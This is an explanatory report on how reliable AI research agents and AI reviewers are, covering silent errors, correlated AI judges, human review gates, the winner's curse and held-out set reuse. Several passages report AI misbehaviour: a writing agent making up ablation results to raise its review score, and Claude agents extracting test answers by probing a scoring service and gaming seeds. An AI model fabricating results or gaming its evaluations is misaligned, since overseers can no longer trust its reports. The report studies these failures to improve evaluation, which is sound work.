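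The least visible errors are in the reasoning. The code may run correctly and the paper may report every number accurately, yet the conclusion doesn't follow. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was correct and came from the right experiment, so neither a rerun nor a provenance check would have found the error.

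Problems of this kind were the most common in the FARS papers. Tang and colleagues found that 23% of reviews described a flawed experimental design, such as a confounded comparison or leaving out unfavorable runs. In 18%, the reviewer objected that the paper's conclusions went beyond what its results supported. Reviewers recorded a formal violation in only 22 of the 64 reviews that described a design flaw, compared with 16 of the 21 that described fabricated results, so a count of formal violations misses many of the errors that are hardest to see.

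### Why silent errors matter more than the total

A system's total error rate is a poor guide to whether people need to review its work, because software can handle some errors, for example by detecting a crash and restarting the job. The p in the break-even formula should therefore count only errors that remain when the reviewer starts.

Suppose one system fails on 20% of its tasks, but 19 out of 20 failures are crashes, so 1% of its tasks end in a silent error. Another system fails on 5% of its tasks, and all of its failures are silent. If an undetected error costs $10,000 and a reviewer catches 60% of silent errors, reviewing every task saves an average of $60 per task for the first system and $300 for the second. At $200 per review, review is worth its cost only for the second system, even though that system fails a quarter as often.

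Silent errors can also do more harm than crashes in a research loop, because a crash wastes one experiment, while many later experiments may build on a wrong result that looks finished.

Companies can also easily measure the wrong thing. Their logs record how often programs crash, but only careful audits can measure the rate of silent errors. A falling crash rate might mean that the agents have become more reliable, or just better at producing something that looks finished.

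Some silent errors come from the tools an agent uses rather than from the model. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 failures that gave no warning across 15 scientific tools that agents can use. Of these, 52 were in the interfaces through which outside services return data, and 25 were in the code connecting those interfaces to the agent. A better model might notice that some of the data look odd, but it would still receive the same faulty data.

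### Do newer models make fewer errors?

The clearest evidence that they do comes from *Into the Unknown*, because it put models of different ages through the same tasks:

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Verdicts that the paper did not match the code | Average share of numbers certified by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 16% | 63% |
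| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 28% | 14% |
| Six other agents | 0 | 56–84% | 8–17% |

The six other agents include Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the predecessors of Opus 5.5, so each company's models have improved a lot. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and passed nearly twice as often. The nine agents did not include its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, or Claude Fable 5.2. The 84% failure rate therefore mostly describes models that their developers have since replaced.

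Opus 5.5's low certification rate is a reason for caution. The judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker could trace far fewer of Opus 5.5's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge examined only a few headline numbers per paper, which Opus 5.5 usually got right, and that many of its other numbers were no easier to trace than those of weaker agents. They have not yet tested this explanation with a hand-labeled sample. If they are right, newer models may be improving fastest on the numbers that people are most likely to check.

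Epoch AI has repeated its test as new models came out. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first attempt, in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable but had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. If the tasks and grading were the same in November, Fable gained about 17 points in a month and Astra gained nothing.

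Other results are older or describe a single run. FARS wrote its papers before late March 2026, so its error rates predate every model in Epoch's November headline, and a similar system today would probably do better. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) found that an agent analyzing astronomical data mostly produced code that ran but gave wrong results when it lacked background information on the field. But that agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the finding is weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake.

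Making up results may also have become less common. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it matters. The writing agent often made up the results, and its review score rose. When Nguyen and Bagci put Claude 5.5 models under similar pressure a year later, the models computed nearly all their new results from the raw data. Better models may be only part of the reason, because the Claude models had the raw data from the start, and the earlier agent had also made up less when it had enough real experimental results.

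## Do human reviewers catch errors that AI reviewers miss?

Human reviewers still catch errors that AI reviewers miss, and vice versa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of the same papers. Three AI reviewers combined missed 41% of the human reviewers' best criticisms. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made.

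### How many errors do people find?

In a trial at the BMJ, a medical journal, researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. More than 400 reviewers read each paper. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on academic publishing. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* also gives an average of 2.6. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers noticed only a fifth of the gaps in how a set of clinical trials reported their methods and results.

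Training doesn't seem to help reviewers much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of their reports. But the trials' results differed, so a modest benefit is possible. In one trial, reviewers spent just under two hours on each paper.

These reviewers worked from a manuscript, so an engineer who can run the code and read the logs may do better. Some of the BMJ's reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But if 30% is typical, half the detection rate in the earlier break-even examples, an error would have to cost twice as much for a review to be worthwhile.

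Reviewers often disagree about the same paper. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which in 2014 and 2021 sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been three quarters, so the decisions were more consistent than chance but still depended heavily on who the reviewers were.

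Disagreement can be useful if reviewers find different real errors. Three reviewers who each independently catch 30% of errors would together catch 66%.

### How good are AI reviewers?

Kim and colleagues used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, for which the human reviews are public. Three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to any supplementary files and code. Scientists from the relevant subfields then judged 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

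GPT-5.2 did best, with 60% of its criticisms passing all three tests, compared with 48% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated highest on each paper and 36% for the one they rated lowest. However, the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct less often than those of the top-rated human (82% to 86%, compared with 92%), though more often than those of the lowest-rated (79%).

A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a given human review, about as many as a second human reviewer did. Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46% of the points, and 59% of those that passed all three tests. The instructions limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, which explains some of the gap. For 83% of the human criticisms, at least one AI reviewer commented on the same part of the paper, but often with a different complaint. Most of the AI reviewers'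 incorrect criticisms came from not knowing the customs of a subfield, losing track of long papers with many files, or treating minor issues as serious.

The points that only AI reviewers raised were mostly sound. The scientists judged 82% of them correct, and 48% passed all three tests.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger deployment, in which the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost less than $1 per paper. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, most of all for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors.

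Of the conference's human reviewers and chairs who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also measured the system's detection rate. They had a language model insert 783 flaws into published papers, one at a time, and compared the full system, which examines a paper in several stages, with a single request for a review:

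| Kind of flaw | Caught with a single request | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of the method | 52% | 75% |
| Definition of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance and relation to earlier work | 26% | 45% |
| All flaws | 43% | 64% |

The full system's overall detection rate is about twice that of the BMJ's reviewers, but the two tests are not directly comparable. In the AAAI test, a language model wrote the flaws and another judged whether each review had caught them. Such flaws may be easier for a model to spot than those that researchers make by accident. The system's final review also left out some flaws that it had already found. Of the significance flaws, the stage that checked for them caught 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

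### Who should judge the reviews?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest claim for AI reviewers. They compared 134 human reviews of 124 papers with reviews of the same papers by Claude Opus 4.8. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on draft papers, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged which reviews were better, and former journal editors judged a sample. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors were told which reviews came from a person.

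The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite, that the best human reviewers were more accurate. Some of the change is probably real progress, since Opus 4.8 is a newer model, but the two experiments also used different papers and judges.

*Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) disputes the result. Li, a computational biologist, argues that AI models reason similarly, so one will tend to favor another's review, and that the editors could not assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers had. Li cites one of the few studies that ask authors or reviewers to judge, Lemberger and colleagues (2026), in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and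 politeness. The AAAI survey was more favorable to AI reviews, but Li notes that the conference did not make authors answer every point in the AI review, as journals usually do.

King and Worthington had tried to address the first objection by choosing a judge from a different company than the reviewer, and by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the preference. The objection about depth is harder to answer, because nobody in the experiment knew which errors the papers contained. A review can be clear, thorough and free of mistakes, and still miss the flaw that makes the paper's main result wrong. The experiment is good evidence that AI reviews are useful to authors, but it does not measure what share of errors the reviews catch.

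Li accepts that AI reviewers are good at spotting errors, and worries more about authors having to answer 30 or more minor points. That burden matters less in an automated research loop, where an agent can answer them, although each false alarm may still lead to an unnecessary experiment.

AI reviewers can also be deceived, as Ananya (2026) reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

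### Why nine AI judges may be worth only two

Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose n reviewers each vote on whether an output is sound. Each vote has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the average vote is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

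The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine reviewers count as nine independent votes if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, but as only about two if ρ is 0.44. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent reviewers, m, approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand reviewers with a correlation of 0.44 would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

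*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. ρ was 0.44 on a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, and 0.39 on a test in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. At 0.39, the nine models are worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the second test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

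Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. On both tests, the panel's majority vote was about as accurate as its best member, or less accurate.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. This estimate comes from tests that treat the answer most of 100 people chose as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. The models' errors were just as correlated in the test with pairs of answers, which does not have this problem.

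*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation, 0.21, among ten models with downloadable weights, which makes them worth 3.5 independent votes. Two judges trained from the same model that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model as the checker therefore reduces the correlation somewhat but doesn't eliminate it.

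People who review code or papers don't usually vote. If any reviewer reports an error, someone can fix it, so what matters is how often every reviewer misses it. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 36% of errors, as in the AAAI test. If a second, equally good AI reviewer's misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.36² = 13%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, both miss

0.36² + 0.44 × 0.36 × 0.64 = 23%.

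Suppose the second reviewer is instead a person who catches 30% of errors, like the BMJ's reviewers, and whose misses are unrelated to the AI's. Together they miss 25% of errors (0.36 × 0.70). The second AI reviewer is slightly more useful than the person and far cheaper.

These rates come from different tests, so the example shows only how the trade-off works. It suggests a company should add a second AI reviewer before a person. But each further AI reviewer would help less, because more of the remaining errors would be ones that most models miss. A person whose misses are unrelated to the models' misses would still catch 30% of those errors. A human reviewer can therefore be worth having even if an AI reviewer catches twice as many errors.

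### Does a model know when it is wrong?

People could review much less if a model checked its own work and asked for help only when it was unsure. One possible problem is that AI models can prefer text that other AI models wrote, as Laurito and colleagues (2025) found in research cited by King and Worthington. This favoritism probably did not explain the lead of OpenAI's agents in *Into the Unknown*.

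A model that checks its own work without bias may still lack the knowledge it needed to get the work right. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of reliably labeled examples needed by more than half. If the same limit applied to an audit that needs people to check 3,000 outputs, such a judge could reduce the number to 1,500 at best.

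Models also differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this rate among the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

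Suppose people review only the questions that a model declines to answer. Of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra can't answer correctly, 59% would get a wrong answer that nobody reviews, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model could reach 0% by declining every question, so a company would also need to know how many questions the model answers correctly.

The test also covers only factual knowledge. Many research errors come from reasoning that the model rates as sound. A model may reliably flag dates it can't supply and still fail to detect a flaw in its experiment.

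### Do people improve the result?

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested whether human review gates make AI research more reliable. They had agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out economics and health research with four large datasets. The agents either worked without interruption or needed a person to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. Three experts who did not know which version produced each result found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without the gates and 16 of 100 with them.

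The gates were not the only difference. In the version with gates, fixed programs also prepared the data and ran the statistics, while in the other version the model wrote this code itself. Zhu and colleagues separated the two changes in a smaller experiment, with 20 runs of each combination:

| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

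The gates lowered the failure rate by 15 percentage points in one case and 25 in the other. Across both cases, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 without, a difference that is just short of conventional statistical significance.

The way Zhu and colleagues counted failures also favors the gates. If a person found a serious flaw and refused to approve publication, the run did not count as a failure. This makes sense if the aim is to keep wrong results from being published, but by this measure a person who rejected everything would have no failures. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with gates lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures. The full design roughly doubled the share of runs with a credible method, from 31% to 65%.

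In one run, the agents tried to measure how a rural health insurance program in China affected inflammation by comparing rural people with city dwellers. The comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the program began, and a standard statistical test showed that they were not. The AI reviewers saw this result but at first understated how serious it was, and the drafts described the problem as one that might be fixable. Software had already found the error, but the person responsible for final approval recognized that it was fatal and stopped the work by refusing to approve the paper.

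Zhu and colleagues compared human approval with no approval at all, not even from another model, so their experiment does not show that the gatekeeper has to be human. A separate AI gatekeeper with the power to stop a run might have prevented many of the same failures, especially if it were a newer model than Sonnet 4.6.

People can also lower the quality of good AI output. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, describes a trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed short business tasks, some with help from one of 13 AI models. On tasks that involved analysis and writing, expert graders gave people working alone an average of 3.5 out of 7. People with AI help averaged about 4.35, no matter how strong their model was, but the strongest models working alone scored above 6.

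Merali concludes that people improved the work of weak models and lowered the quality of strong models' work toward their own level. The grades fit this explanation, but some participants may never have seen a draft worth 6 out of 7, because they asked the model for the wrong thing or used it for only part of the task. They also had a reason to hurry, because they earned a fixed fee for each task and a bonus for any grade of 5 or more. The participants were doing the tasks themselves, so they may have behaved differently from a reviewer who sees a finished result.

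The trial still suggests that companies that keep human reviewers could, as a precaution, have them report problems instead of rewriting the output. Rewriting can introduce new errors, whereas the agent can test each reported problem before it changes anything.

Anthropic tested Claude on research decisions, using 129 moments from records of researchers working with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its staff showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was judged better 64% of the time by April 2026.

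Anthropic then repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Neither figure is a fair overall comparison, because Anthropic knew how each human choice had turned out when it picked the moments. Suppose every decision belonged to one of the two groups, and a model won 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn and 20% of the time in the other group. The model would then win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers took a wrong turn more than 68% of the time. Researchers presumably do better than that, so letting these models make every decision would probably have made the research worse. The models could still have been useful as a second opinion if someone could tell which suggestion was better without knowing how the session would end.

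A company can measure what its human reviewers add by having people and AI review the same outputs separately. Suppose the AI finds 60 errors and people find 30, of which the AI also found 20. People have then added ten errors that the AI missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. People found a third of the errors that the AI found. If they also found a third of all errors, their 30 implies a total of 90. People and AI found 70 between them, so both missed 20. If they tend to miss the same errors, the number missed is higher than 20.

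## Why does the best-scoring result look better than it is?

A reviewer can check an experiment line by line, find no mistake, and still accept an exaggerated result. Suppose a loop tries ten changes to a program, and none makes a real difference. On a small test, the ten versions will still get slightly different scores by luck. If the loop keeps the version with the highest score, its log will show a gain that doesn't exist. This is called the *winner's curse*. When a loop chooses a candidate for its high score, that score is biased upward, even if the scoring code has no bugs and the agent is honest.

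### How large is the bias?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out the size of the bias for one round of a loop. The loop proposes K candidates and measures each one's gain over the current version on n test items. The candidates' true gains have standard deviation s. Each measured gain also includes luck. Some of it is shared by all the candidates, because they face the same items and the same current version, and this part averages out to zero on fresh items. The rest is specific to each candidate and has standard deviation e, where e² is the noise variance per item divided by n.

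The measured gains therefore have a standard deviation of σ, where σ² = s² + e². The share of their variance that comes from real differences is

h² = s² / σ².

On average, the best of K measured gains is σ × κ above the mean of the group, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16). If the true gains and the noise are both normally distributed, only the fraction h² of that lead is real. The remainder is the overstatement:

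overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Suppose four candidates have true gains with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the candidate-specific noise variance is 0.05 per item. With 16 items, e is √(0.05/16), or 5.6 points, so σ is 5.9 points and h² is only 11%. The winner seems to be 6.1 points better than the average candidate, but 5.4 of those points are luck. With 256 items, h² rises to 67% and the part due to luck falls to 0.8 points.

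| Candidates | Test items | Winner's real lead (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 256 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Testing 16 candidates on 16 items takes as many evaluations as testing four candidates on 64 items and finds an equally good winner, but it overstates that winner's lead by four times as much. A loop that tries many ideas on a small test can therefore make real progress, but much less than its log records.

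The bias gets worse if most candidates are harmful and the loop keeps only those that seem to beat the current version. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too high by 7.6 points on average, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points.

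### What happens over many rounds?

Hu and Tang tested this on small open models from the Qwen family that rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model saw its current instruction and four examples that it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on the selection set. The tasks were to classify questions, classify messages from bank customers, and solve grade-school math problems. The loop reused the same selection set in every round, as most such systems do, and Hu and Tang scored the results on 600 held-out items. For the main experiment they wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each version eight times. All figures are in percentage points:

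| Model and task | Real gain, 16 selection items | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 selection items | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, questions | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B model, questions | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, bank messages | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, math | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On the bank messages, the reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, although held-out accuracy had fallen slightly. More selection items led to better choices on the question task but made no clear difference on the other two tasks.

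In separate runs that scored every proposed rewrite on held-out items, most rewrites after the first round did harm. Only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. Using a stronger model to write them made little difference. A frontier model would presumably propose fewer harmful rewrites, but in any loop, improvements will become harder to find as the system gets better.

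The bias matters most for systems that are already good, because it can easily exceed the real gain. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction, loops with 16 items reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two classification tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other. Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions. Starting from its own best program with 16 validation items, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

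The model behind the formula, adjusted for a loop that accepts only apparent improvements, predicted the average bias well in the first round. With 16 items, it predicted a bias of 9.0 points, and the observed bias was 9.1. Its predictions for individual tasks were sometimes off by several points.

The formula no longer applies once a loop reuses its test items. A version that won partly by luck has an inflated score, and new versions have to beat that score on the same items. This may be why later acceptances with 16 items overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, rather than the 9.7 that fresh items would have produced. The total bias still grew, from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the second half of the run. An inflated score may also cause the loop to reject real improvements, which Hu and Tang call lock-in, but their experiments could not establish how often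 this happens.

### Stricter rules or fresh test items?

One response is to demand stronger evidence before the loop accepts a change. Hu and Tang compared three rules that do this with *greedy* selection, which accepts anything that scores higher. The first rule required a statistically significant improvement, the second chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, and the third used a pilot experiment to estimate how far to discount each measured gain.

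None of these rules reliably beat greedy selection over whole runs. With 16 items, the confirmation rule finished an average of 1.6 points behind it and the discounting rule 2.1 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test missed 7 to 12 points of real gain on the question task because it accepted almost no changes. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted two, while greedy selection accepted 22. Sixteen items are too few to distinguish real improvements from lucky ones, so a stricter rule rejects both.

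The remedy that worked corrects the reported gain without changing how the loop selects candidates. Hu and Tang set aside 64 items that the loop never used for selection and scored only the starting and final versions on them. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 items uses to compare candidates. Such loops overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average. Scoring on the fresh items removed this bias and reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7.

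An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in these runs. The check can therefore show that a set of loops made progress on average, but it often can't show whether a particular loop did. Using 128 fresh items reduces the error to 4.4 points, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

A program can do this entire check by storing the fresh items and running the comparison. A person reading the winning instruction can't tell how much of its score was luck. But the items stay fresh only as long as nobody uses their scores to decide what to keep.

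### Four ways a score can mislead

The winner's curse is one form of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the highest score also selects for whatever else raises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates tend to be good, but not as good as their height suggests. The winner's curse works the same way, with luck as the other factor. This mechanism is the easiest to correct, because researchers can estimate statistically how far to discount the winner, for example with h².

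*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches unusual cases in which the score no longer correlates with the goal. One run of Karpathy's loop adopted smaller batches, which may be an example if they helped only because each experiment was so short.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a system can learn to write longer answers without making them more informative.

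*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when the system being evaluated manipulates the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this. By April 2026, however, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Claude agents had extracted test answers from the service that scored their work.

Adding test items of the same kind reduces only the regressional error. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes what it calls inversion, in which the candidate with the higher overall score is worse because it did damage in a part of the problem that matters. A medical model might gain on common diseases and lose on a rare but deadly one. A larger test would confirm the higher average more precisely. Finding the damage requires separate scores for each group of cases, and somebody has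 to decide which groups matter.

### Why does a held-out set wear out?

A held-out set gives a fair estimate because the candidate doesn't depend on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reuse breaks this condition, because once one candidate's score influences what the loop tries next, later candidates depend on the held-out items too. Standard corrections for testing many candidates don't solve the problem, because they assume the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw a score.

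The agents that extracted test answers show how much can be learned from a score. The test consisted of yes-or-no questions, and the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. For each of the five questions it was least certain about, an agent changed only that answer and checked whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Even without cheating, a loop can gradually pick up the same kind of information by accident when it keeps changes that happen to suit the test items.

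In machine-learning competitions on the platform Kaggle, entrants repeatedly check their models against one test set, and the organizers then score the final entries on a fresh one. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting to the reused test set.

Dwork and colleagues propose releasing less information. In one of their methods, the analyst learns only that the held-out result is close to the training result, unless the two differ by too much. Another works by limiting how much the loop can learn. If everything a loop has learned from the held-out set fits into k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k different candidates it could end up with. If each has a probability of at most β of getting a misleading score, the probability that any of them does is at most 2^k × β. Since β shrinks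 exponentially as the set grows, a large set can safely be used to answer many questions.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, applied this idea to research agents built on Claude. After each experiment, they told the agent only whether its new model had beaten the best one so far. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. With 5,000 test items and at most 50 submissions, the mathematics guarantees with 95% confidence that measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of the truth for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh successive improvement.

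They also found little overfitting when agents did see exact scores. A new agent with no access to the test set could usually match the winning method's performance from a 32-token description of it (a few dozen words at most). A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular test items. Overfitting did appear when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score, and new agents could not reproduce the extra gain from a short description. Checking whether new agents could reproduce the score this way caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

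These results are compatible with Hu and Tang's, because most of the test sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items. With the noise in the earlier example, 5,000 items would give a standard error of only 0.3 points. Reusing a test set is therefore a minor problem when a loop has thousands of test items and an honest agent. But tests of long research tasks are seldom that large, and METR's has about 230 tasks.

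Adding test items also doesn't remove the luck in training. The same method can produce better or worse models depending on the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. *AIRA_2* (2026) warns that inferior methods can survive selection because of a lucky seed. It also cites an experiment on machine-learning competitions in which choosing each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure probably overstates the harm from poor selection, because choosing by test score also favors entries that got lucky on the test.

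### Do the gains carry over?

The winner's curse reduces a gain but doesn't necessarily eliminate it, so in practice we need to know how much of the gain remains in a new setting. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors is a good example because its main result was so large. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for people.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, because the agents could submit without limit. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but the 97% is still the best of a great many attempts.

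Most of that gain was nevertheless real. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method closed 94% of the gap on a new set of math tasks and 47% on coding tasks, about twice what people had achieved on coding. The researchers allowed some retuning for each dataset. The second-best method closed 75% on math but made coding results worse.

Applying one of the agents' methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved its score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had closed 78% of the gap, so the 97% method may never have been tested on a production model. They tried only one simple way of drawing a signal from Sonnet 4 and suspect that the signal was too weak. If they are right, the method depended on a feature that the small models had and the new setting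 lacked. More test items from the original dataset would not have revealed this dependence.

Even a test on harder or unfamiliar data can fail to expose a shortcut if the data share the quirk that the shortcut relies on. On math, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues found that such shortcuts also worked on their out-of-distribution tests.

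Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had stronger protection against selection effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. For each behavior, the agents optimized a combined score on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so the agents could not score well by overfitting to only one.

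Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark secret from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations, which they had not used to make the choice. For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The chosen methods also beat it in almost all the Petri tests, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the results did not generalize.

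This is much better evidence of transfer than the April experiment gave, although beating an untrained model is easier than keeping the whole gain. The newer agents may also have been better researchers, so the improved design may not explain all of the difference.

The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' result is biased upward because it is the best of about 150 methods, and that the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and people closed 20%. But the human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the best method in each run. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

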